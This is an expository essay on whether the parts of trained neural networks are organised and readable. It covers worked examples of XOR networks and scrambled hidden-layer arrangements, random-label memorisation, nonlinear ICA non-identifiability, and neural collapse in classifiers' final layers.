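# Must the components of a trained neural network be organised and simple enough for people to read?

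## What would it mean for a network's parts to be organised and readable?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what each calculation does. To train a network, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands or millions of times. The procedure scores only the outputs, so it does not reward the calculations in between for being tidy or for matching ideas people have.

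Some parts of a trained network match concepts that people recognise. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes parts of an image classifier that respond to curves at a particular angle, and another part that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog faces. The same classifier has a part that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious feature in common. Researchers disagree about how typical the tidy cases are, partly because "interpretable" has several meanings and a network can be interpretable in one sense but not in others.

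### A network small enough to work by hand

Engineers arrange a network's calculations in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, with one number from each unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and applies a fixed function f to z. The result is the unit's activation a, which the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* writes as a = f(z). A common choice of f is the rectified linear function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

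Take the task of reporting whether exactly one of two switches is on, a function logicians call exclusive or, XOR. A single layer cannot compute it. One extra layer between input and output is enough, and the university text *Breaking Through* uses the case to explain what such a "hidden" layer contributes: it moves the inputs into new coordinates where the two answers become easy to separate. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, these weights do the job:

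h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Switches | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pair (h₁, h₂) is the hidden layer's activation vector. The vectors for all inputs form the layer's representation, which here is three points in a plane because the two inputs with one switch on produce the same vector. The last line of the calculation is the readout, which turns a representation into an output.

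Unit h₂ is active only when both switches are on. Unit h₁ counts the switches that are on. The combination h₁ − h₂ equals 1 when at least one switch is on and 0 otherwise, which neither unit does alone. A weighted combination like this is a direction, because it defines a line in the plane along which activation vectors can be measured. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the example, both switches feed h₂, and h₂ feeds the output with weight −2, which cancels the count when both switches are on.

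A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network encodes and uses, but researchers share no formal definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the term applied to neurons, directions and nodes of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adopts a distinction from the philosophy of representation between a vehicle, the thing inside the system that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. In the switch network, h₂ is a vehicle and "both switches are on" is its content. Many arguments about whether features "exist" go wrong because they confuse the two.

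In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties people understand, which would exclude anything a protein-folding model may have found that chemists have not. The third, which they adopt as a working definition, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

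The difficulty already arises in the switch example, where the network has only two hidden units. In the hidden layer, "both on" corresponds to the direction h₂, "at least one on" to h₁ − h₂, "exactly one on" to h₁ − 2h₂, and "how many are on" to h₁. Any two of these four are enough to rebuild both activations exactly, so there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one pair over another as the features the network "really" has.

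### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who calls a network interpretable may mean that it can be divided into components, that the components are organised, that their description is short, or that a person can understand the description. A network can meet any of the first three conditions without meeting the next one.

A network is easy to divide into parts. The switch network splits into nine numbers (six weights and three constants, two of which are zero), and a large language model splits into hundreds of billions. The split loses no information but adds very little understanding, because a weight is only the strength of one activation's effect on another. Olah points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that one can understand a weight only after understanding the activations at both of its ends.

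A network can also be divided into parts in endless other ways. Language models represent words as vectors, and Elhage and colleagues note that one could multiply all of those vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but its coordinates would be entirely different. Dividing a network into the parts its engineers designed may not work well either. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that neurons, layers and attention heads (which move information between words in a language model) are all poor units to use. Since every network can be divided into components somehow, the claim to test is that some particular division is better than the rest.

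A network can be divided completely into parts that still have no organisation, meaning no regular structure that would allow a description shorter than a list of all the values. Suppose an engineer sets every weight by tossing coins, before any training. The network still divides into weights, but almost certainly nobody can compress the list. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are at least 11 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened that much. Training on data that has patterns moves the weights away from their random start, which makes structure plausible but doesn't establish how much there is or which division will show it.

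An organised description can still be too long for a person to read. Consider a lookup table that lists a function's inputs in numerical order. One line states the rule for the input column, and each row clearly gives the output for one input. The table for XOR has four rows, but the table for a function of thirty on-off switches has more than a billion, and if the outputs follow no rule, every one of them has to be listed. A network that had only memorised its training examples would be something like this table, with far too many entries for anyone to read through even though each one is clear.

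A short description of a calculation may not help a person understand it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed number of bits. Programmers can write one in a few dozen lines, and its designers choose the steps so that changing a single bit of the file flips about half of the output bits, with no discernible pattern. A reader could carry out every step by hand and still be unable to say what the seventeenth output bit detects, because it doesn't correspond to any property of the file other than the result of the calculation itself.

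A component is readable if a person can state what it does and use that statement to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Being able to compute its output by hand is not enough. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

Readability as defined here depends partly on the reader, while the other three claims do not. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network, of the type used for language models, that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums by carrying. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Olah and colleagues had milder difficulty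 with units that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and blur on the other. The units puzzled them at first but later seemed a simple, sensible way to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

So failing to read a component is weak evidence that nobody can read it. Some components may still stay opaque. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and explicitly drop the requirement that it have a natural human description.

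### Simulating the whole and understanding the parts

A billion-row table and a hash function are hard to read in different ways, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, supplies the terms for the difference. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. His example of the latter is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, with a node that means "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". (He also discusses transparency of the training algorithm, such as a proof that training always reaches the same solution. Linear models have this and deep networks do not.)

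The switch network passes both tests. The hash function comes close to being simulatable, given enough patience, but its parts have no meaning. The table has meaningful parts but is too large for anyone to survey. Lipton points out, however, that a huge decision tree can still be quick to run because any one input uses only a small part of it, and a person can likewise look up one row of the table in a moment.

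Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently readable. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. So a neural network is not necessarily a black box, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. A person still cannot work through the whole computation of a network with hundreds of billions of weights, so any hope of reading one depends on reading its parts.

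A part can also mislead when read alone, because its meaning may depend on other parts. Lipton observes that in a linear model, where each weight seems to show the strength of an association, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Elhage and colleagues address a related worry with a narrower sense of "decomposability", in which activations are decomposable if they break into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. Without some independence of this kind, reading a network part by part saves no work. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

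### What mechanistic interpretability assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to read a network's parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for "succinctly explaining the behavior of neural networks" through their internal representations and computations, so brevity is part of the aim. Olah compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code and the activations to its memory, and the engineer has to work out which parts of memory form each variable and what that variable represents. He considers this division of memory essential to understanding the network, while modular structure, which programmers usually prize, only makes understanding easier. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network, describing what its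 components do, and testing those descriptions.

Superposition is a common obstacle to reading a network's parts. It occurs when a layer encodes more features than it has units, using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, but Elhage and colleagues showed, in small networks trained on synthetic data, that the interference does little harm when few features are present at once.

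A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's recorded activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information along some direction, but the network may not use the information.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This produces candidate features without anyone naming a concept beforehand, but someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, if anything.

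*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the belief behind interpretability tools, which is that networks "admit a human-understandable, mechanistic description" that careful reverse engineering can uncover. The paper adds that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. Informally, many researchers suppose that activations encode the state of internal variables, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms a person can understand at some level. This belief combines the claims that a network has distinct parts, that the parts are organised, and that a person can understand them, and evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others. For example, a probe that finds a direction for "noun" supports the idea that activations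 encode variables, but it doesn't show whether a person could follow the algorithm that uses that direction.

Simon and colleagues also list more technical assumptions that they want a mathematical theory of training to make precise and, where necessary, to challenge:

- linear representability: features correspond to meaningful directions;
- locality: features and circuits sit in identifiable subsets of the network's components;
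- sparsity: any one feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs;
- compositionality: complex computations arise from simpler, modular ones.

Each of these four assumptions has experimental support, but none has a general derivation from the way networks train, and Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem. Barez and colleagues likewise call the field's core hypotheses "not yet rigorously proven", and treat linear representability as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples. With theorems about the four assumptions, researchers would know where to divide a network and how regular to expect the parts to be. It is harder to express mathematically whether a person could then read those parts. Simon and colleagues grant that functions with everyday meaning are hard to describe mathematically, and give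 the example of writing a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels.

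## Could the lower layers arrange samples in arbitrary ways?

A network could in principle give perfect outputs while its lower layers, the ones nearer the input, held the samples in an arrangement that nobody could make sense of. The argument for this rests on three premises:

- The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, depends on the hidden layers only through the outputs.
- The readout needs only certain separations. To tell cats from dogs it needs the cats on one side of a boundary and the dogs on the other, and it makes no difference where each cat sits among the other cats.
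- The lower layers are expressive enough to put the training samples almost anywhere.

If all three hold, many arrangements give the same outputs, and most of them need not have parts that a person can read.

The premise about the loss is close to true by definition, although engineers often add a penalty on the size of the weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) draws the same conclusion for image classifiers. The loss directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them, and any separability in lower layers "happens only as a by-product".

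### Four objects, two arrangements

Take four objects that differ in shape and colour. Let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The network has to report the shape. Here are two ways a hidden layer with two units could place the objects:

| Object | Arrangement (s, c) | Arrangement (s, s·c) |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| Blue circle | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) |
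| Red square | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |

The only difference is that the two squares have swapped places. A linear readout gets the shape from either arrangement by taking the first number, so the loss is the same for both.

A linear readout can get colour from the arrangement (s, c) by taking the second number, but it cannot get colour from (s, s·c). In that arrangement, the red objects sit at opposite corners of a square and the blue ones at the other two corners. The midpoint between the reds is (0, 0), and so is the midpoint between the blues, so no straight line can separate the reds from the blues. This is the same XOR problem as with the two switches. The layer still holds the information, since multiplying the two numbers gives c, but a linear readout cannot multiply them.

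The second unit of the scrambled arrangement is positive for red circles and blue squares. A person could describe this property, but no one would think to look for it, and training a network on shape alone does nothing to prevent it.

The number of such alternatives grows quickly with the number of objects. Suppose there are eight objects, which also differ in size, and eight fixed positions at the corners of a cube, four on each side of the readout's boundary. The four circles can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, and so can the four squares, so 4!·4! = 576 placements keep every label correct. A linear readout could also recover colour from only 64 of these, and both colour and size from only 8. In those 8, each unit tracks one property, up to a change of sign. With a thousand objects in two equal classes, the number of correct placements has more than 2,200 digits.

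### Changing the layer and keeping the function

The 576 placements agree on eight objects but might treat a ninth differently. There is a more general version in which the output stays the same for every possible input. Write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h stands for the lower layers and g for the layers above them. Let φ be any invertible function on the hidden vectors, that is, any rearrangement that φ⁻¹ can undo. Now replace h by φ∘h, which applies h and then φ, and replace g by g∘φ⁻¹. The new network computes

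g(φ⁻¹(φ(h(x)))) = g(h(x)) = f(x).

Testing the outputs cannot distinguish the two networks. In the four-object example, φ maps (a, b) to (a, ab), and it is its own inverse when a is +1 or −1.

An invertible φ loses no information, but it can make the information much harder to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image data. The dump contains at least as much information, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to run from the lion.

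Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom this leaves in the simplest case, a two-layer network with no nonlinear function between the layers. Its output is W₂W₁x, which stays the same if W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q, as with the word vectors of the previous section. There is even more freedom when the inputs vary in ways that don't matter to the task, because the hidden layer can carry those variations too, as long as the readout cancels them. To demonstrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues chose weights that perfectly solve a task of linking items to their places in a hierarchy, while the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant.

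A nonlinear layer allows fewer such changes, because each unit applies ReLU or some other function separately, so the next layer can't generally undo an arbitrary matrix applied to the units' inputs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that for one hidden layer a broad class of function-preserving changes can be reduced to adding, duplicating and scaling units. These operations can still greatly change the distances between hidden vectors. For example, the switch network of the previous section computes the same output if we add a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(100x₁), with a readout weight of zero. But the hidden vectors for "only the first switch on" and "only the second switch on", which were both (1, 0), become (1, 0, 100) and (1, 0, 0), and the distances between inputs now depend almost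 entirely on the first switch. Using such operations on XOR networks, Theiss and colleagues produced pairs that compute the same function but whose patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a rotation, which is a linear change, can spread two separate computations over every unit of a layer and still leave each with its own subspace, or set of directions. Examining the units one at a time would not reveal that the computations are separate, but looking for the right directions could. A nonlinear φ, such as the map to (s, s·c), can leave a property with no corresponding direction.

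### Can real networks place samples so freely?

The premise about expressive lower layers is an empirical matter, at least in part, and the best-known evidence comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took standard image classifiers and replaced all the training labels with random ones, so that a photograph of a truck might count as a frog and the next truck as a ship. They used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. These are the results for the Inception networks they trained, with the usual techniques against memorisation switched off:

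| Data | Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks trained with random labels learned the labels of their training images perfectly or almost perfectly. The training settings were unchanged, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks could do no better than guessing on new images, because the labels were random. Networks also fitted random labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with pure noise.

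The experiment does not show which layers were responsible, so it does not quite establish that the lower ones can arrange samples arbitrarily. A theorem in the same paper comes closer. It shows that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for any n distinct samples, each a list of d numbers. Such a network can be built by projecting the samples onto a line so that no two coincide, then numbering them from left to right. The network has n hidden units, with thresholds set so that the first unit is active for every sample, the second for all but the first sample, and so on until the last unit is active only for the last sample. The output weights are then chosen in order. The first weight sets the output for sample 1, and each later weight sets the output for its own sample without changing the outputs for earlier samples.

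If the output is a coordinate of a position, this construction gives a way to arrange samples. Each additional coordinate needs n more output weights and can reuse all the other weights. For CIFAR10, one coordinate takes a little over 100,000 weights, and the small Inception network in the experiment had 1.65 million.

Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, can limit this freedom. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on, AlexNet, an older image classifier, failed to fit random labels, although the other networks they tried on CIFAR10 still fit them. The same networks also do well on natural data, which is more puzzling. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that deep networks generalise without being restricted, even effectively, to a simple class of functions. So the premise about expressive layers holds for networks of ordinary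 size, but expressiveness alone does not predict what they will learn.

### Unlabelled data leave the factors open

Even if shape and colour vary independently in the world, a network trained to find independent factors need not find those two. If all four objects are equally common, s and c are independent, like two fair coin flips. But s and s·c are also independent, because each of their four combinations still turns up a quarter of the time, so independence gives no reason to prefer the readable pair, s and c.

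Statisticians call the general problem independent component analysis (ICA). The aim is to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the sources can be recovered up to their order, scale and sign. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, and that these differ in non-trivial ways, unlike those in the linear case.

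*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) gives the construction behind this, which goes back to work by Darmois in the 1950s. Suppose the data consist of two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Let z₁ be the fraction of all cases with a smaller x₁, and let z₂ be the fraction with a smaller x₂ among the cases that share the same x₁. Whatever x₁ is, z₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ are independent. But z₁ depends on x₁ alone. For photographs, this would make the first pixel one of the independent factors behind the picture, and the same construction could start with any other pixel. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this conclusion absurd.

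Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a version aimed at neural networks. Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor behind the data changes only one of its components. Suppose independent factors z generate the data. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same probability distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. In the simplest case, z is a pair of independent Gaussian variables of equal spread, and f rotates them by 45 degrees. Since a generator that starts from f(z) and undoes f produces the same data, a method that has only the data cannot identify the true factors. Here f plays the role of φ, with the added requirement that it preserve the distribution.

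Locatello and colleagues also tested this in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. They scored the results against the known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and how strongly it was applied together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the number that determines a run's starting weights and other chance events. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors.

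The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues accept this, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the separated factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) both explain that extra information, such as the order of samples in time or a label that shifts the factors' distributions, can restore a unique answer. A classifier's labels constrain only what they depend on, so in the four-object example the shape labels leave colour as free as before.

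### What is possible and what training selects

The argument succeeds in showing that readable components are not logically necessary. One unreadable arrangement with perfect outputs would be enough, and there are usually infinitely many. But the fact that readable arrangements are a tiny minority doesn't imply that training will almost never find one. Eight placements in 576 would mean a 1 in 72 chance only if training chose placements uniformly at random. Simon and colleagues describe deep learning theory as having moved from studying what is possible to trying to explain what networks actually do, and the arrangement argument belongs to the older kind of theory.

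Training starts from random weights, which do not scatter the samples at random. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% going up the layers. Similar inputs evidently stay similar enough for a simple classifier to work. Even training on meaningless labels, which best demonstrates the freedom to arrange samples arbitrarily, does not destroy all of this structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows, by analysis and experiment, that the main directions of variation in the weights come to align with those in the data.

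Pressure towards small weights removes much of the remaining freedom. The extra unit in the switch network, with its incoming weight of 100, would add 10,000 to a penalty on squared weights without improving accuracy. It would also make the network fragile, because an error of 0.01 in its readout weight would shift the output by 1 whenever the first switch was on. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest weights all share one geometry, up to rotations and reflections, and that the training data completely determine this geometry. In the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy then have similar hidden vectors, which rules out the elephant arrangement. They also find that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights forces it towards representations of this kind. Theiss and colleagues extend the result about small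 weights to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, under certain conditions.

This kind of geometry is organised, but the individual units need not be readable. Any rotation of the activations works equally well, so the individual numbers in the hierarchy task still look arbitrary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that a rotated layer of AlexNet, a real classifier, discriminates exactly as well as the original.

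People often object first that a network must handle new samples. This rules out only the version of the argument in which a layer places each training image by its own separate rule. Such a layer would be useless on new images, as the bottom row of the random-label results shows. To generalise, h must respond to something that the cats have in common. But if it does, φ∘h followed by g∘φ⁻¹ generalises just as well, because it is the same function. Braun and colleagues confirm this for their linear networks, where low error on new data does not by itself guarantee that the representation is related to the task.

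Requiring more outputs constrains the arrangement more. If the network with eight objects must output colour as well as shape through a linear readout, the number of possible placements falls from 576 to 64. If it must output size too, only the 8 placements with one property per unit remain. This overstates the constraint, because the objects are restricted to the corners of a fixed cube. If they could be placed anywhere, the whole cube could be rotated and the readout adjusted to match. The properties would still lie along directions, though, and a curved scramble like s·c would be impossible. In the linear case, the number of independent directions that the hidden layer must preserve equals the number of independent ways in which the correct outputs vary with the inputs. A network that has to output only "cat" or "dog" has far more room for strange arrangements than a language model, which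 must score every word in its vocabulary from the same final vector.

Scrambling also uses capacity, because the later layers have to undo φ. A small scramble takes few extra units to undo. For example, if a layer holds a = s and b = s·c, two more units recover the colour as ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1. An arbitrary shuffle of a million images has no such formula, so the later layers would need something like a lookup table to reverse it.

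Measurements suggest that trained networks do not usually scramble and unscramble samples in this way. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, after each of its sixteen main blocks. A probe on the raw input got 99% of images wrong, one after the last block got 31% wrong, and the error fell at every step except one, where it rose by one percentage point. They found this regularity surprising because the loss does not directly require it. The lower layers still have the most freedom in how they arrange samples. After the first four blocks the probes still got 87% of images wrong, so the measurements put little restriction on those layers. The top has the least freedom, because only one linear map remains to turn the representation into an answer. Experiments also find a pattern there called neural collapse, in which the samples of each class gather around a single point.

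## What arrangement does training choose in the last layer?

Papyan, Han and Donoho first described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). Engineers usually go on training an image classifier after it gets every training image right, because the loss also depends on how confident the network is and can still fall. A statistician, Papyan and colleagues remark, might expect the last layer of such a network to be arbitrary and to differ from case to case. They found the same four regularities in one network after another:

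- The hidden vectors of all training images in a class close in on a single point, the class mean.
- Once the average of all the class means is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can share. They are the corners of a regular simplex, the shape that continues the series of equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron.
- The readout weights for a class point in the same direction as its class mean.
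- The network picks whichever class has the nearest mean.

Some of these regularities follow from others. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the classes have collapsed to the corners of a simplex and the readout is the best one for those points, then the readout lines up with the class means and assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

They trained 480 networks, using three types of network, seven image datasets with equal numbers of images per class, and several learning rates. Their measures of collapse kept improving long after the training error reached zero. Accuracy on new images also rose over that period in 18 of the 21 pairings of network type and dataset, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and one network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

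### The angle between classes

Let v₁, …, v_K be the centred means of K classes, scaled to length 1. Because they have equal lengths and add up to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero. Multiplied out, it contains K products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and K(K − 1) products of different vectors, each equal to the cosine of the common angle θ:

0 = K + K(K − 1) cos θ, so cos θ = −1/(K − 1).

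| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° | equilateral triangle |
| 4 | −1/3 | 109.5° | regular tetrahedron |
| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° | regular simplex in nine dimensions |

The angles cannot all be wider than this, because the squared length of a sum is never negative. With a thousand classes, the angles are very close to right angles.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that the average cosine between K centred vectors of equal length is always −1/(K − 1), even if the angles between them differ. The average alone therefore cannot show that the angles are equal. The four corners of a square, for example, have two opposite pairs with cosine −1 and four neighbouring pairs with cosine 0, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a tetrahedron. Abrahao withdrew earlier claims that had relied on such averages. Papyan and colleagues also measured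 how much the individual cosines varied, and the variation shrank towards zero, so this objection does not affect their result.

### A model with completely free placement

The argument for arbitrary arrangements assumes that the lower layers can put training samples almost anywhere. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) built a mathematical model on this assumption in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. Their unconstrained features model, which others call the layer-peeled model, removes the images and every layer below the last hidden one. It keeps the labels and lets the optimiser set the hidden vector of each training sample to any value.

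Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version close to ordinary training. With K classes, n samples in each, and hidden vectors hₖᵢ of d numbers, the quantity to minimise is

(1/Kn) Σₖ Σᵢ L(Whₖᵢ + b, k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

Here W and b are the readout's weights and constants, and H holds all the hidden vectors. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The remaining terms penalise the squares of the entries of W, H and b, with strengths set by the three λs.

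Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes are equally large and d is at least K, every global minimum shows complete collapse onto a simplex. If d is greater than K, there are no worse local minima where training could get stuck. Their full proof uses lower bounds on the loss, but a shorter argument shows where the simplex comes from.

1. Hold the readout fixed. Every sample of a class now poses the same problem, which is to find the vector with the lowest sum of loss and penalty. This sum is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), so it has a single lowest point, and all samples of the class go there.
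2. The loss depends on W and H only through the table of scores Z = WH. The smallest penalty that can produce a given Z is proportional to the sum of its singular values (the strengths of its independent dimensions), which is a convex function of Z. The whole objective is therefore convex in Z, and it doesn't change if we renumber the classes. Take a best table and average it over all renumberings. By convexity the average is at least as good, so some best table has one score for the correct class and another for every wrong class.
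3. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between a sample's scores, so shifting them to add up to zero leaves the loss unchanged and reduces the penalty. The cheapest way to factor the resulting table into W and H puts the class vectors at the corners of a simplex and lines up the readout weights with them.

Comparing a square with a tetrahedron shows why even spacing gives a lower loss. Suppose there are four classes, all vectors have length 1, and the readout weights equal the class vectors. In the square, the correct class scores 1 higher than its two neighbours and 2 higher than the opposite corner. In the tetrahedron, it scores 4/3 higher than each of the other three. The average margin is the same, but the square's two narrower margins raise the cross-entropy more than its one wider margin lowers it. The loss is about 0.63 for the square and 0.58 for the tetrahedron, with identical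 penalties.

Even when the optimiser can put every sample anywhere, the loss and the penalty on size together determine the arrangement, up to rotation. An explicit penalty may not be necessary. Mixon and colleagues used squared error with no penalty, so many arrangements had zero loss. They started gradient descent close to zero, and the part of the hidden vectors that matched the readout grew fastest early on. In their simulations, starting nearer to zero brought the final arrangement closer to full collapse.

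The model simplifies real training. Engineers penalise the weights of all layers, not the hidden vectors. But when Zhu and colleagues trained a real network with the model's penalty, they found similar collapse and nearly the same accuracy. Real classes are also often unequal in size. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains that the arrangement then becomes a distorted simplex that depends on how frequent the labels are.

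### Order that carries no content

A simplex can be perfectly regular without favouring the properties people would look for. Return to the four coloured shapes, with s for shape and c for colour, and suppose the network must now name each object, so that "red circle" and "blue circle" are separate classes. The corners of a tetrahedron can be written as (s, c, s·c):

| Object | Position |
|---|---|
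| Red circle | (+1, +1, +1) |
| Blue circle | (+1, −1, −1) |
| Red square | (−1, +1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1, +1) |

The red circle is as far from the blue circle, which has the same shape, as from the blue square, which shares neither its shape nor its colour. Shape, colour and the scrambled property s·c each have a direction, and all three are equally strong.

It also makes no difference which class goes to which corner. Zhu and colleagues fixed the readout weights as a simplex and trained only the other layers. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10, these networks were as accurate as networks that learned their readout weights. An engineer can therefore assign classes to corners before training.

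In the clearest demonstration, Zhu and colleagues gave every CIFAR10 training image a random label and trained networks of several widths. The networks wide enough to memorise the labels also collapsed, with each corner of the simplex holding a random mixture of trucks, frogs, ships and other classes. The layer is highly organised, since "ten equally spaced points" describes it almost completely. But a person could only state what a point stands for by listing its images, and the list would not let them predict where a new image would land.

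Collapse is poor evidence that a network has learned anything general. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with three optimisation methods, and all the networks collapsed, but their accuracy on new images differed noticeably. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a network that collapses on its CIFAR10 training images but not on test images. It also reports several settings in which more collapse in training goes with worse test performance. However, Galanti and colleagues found collapse on test images and even on new classes, according to *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023).

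### Finer structure inside a collapsed class

Yang and colleagues asked whether the last layer keeps any information about the images when a class shrinks towards a point. They merged the ten CIFAR10 classes into five by pairing classes that had little in common, such as cats with ships and aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the five labels alone. By the usual measures, the last layer collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes.

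To measure how much information remained, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five clusters in two without using the original labels. They then trained a linear probe on the ten resulting groups. When the groups were matched to the original classes in the most favourable way, the probe classified more than 93% of test images correctly, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

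The surviving structure also reflected how similar the images were. When Yang and colleagues trained on the twenty official superclasses that group CIFAR-100's hundred classes, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but separate from buses and trains, and crabs stayed mixed with lobsters. Networks trained on randomly merged superclasses separated the original classes much more clearly.

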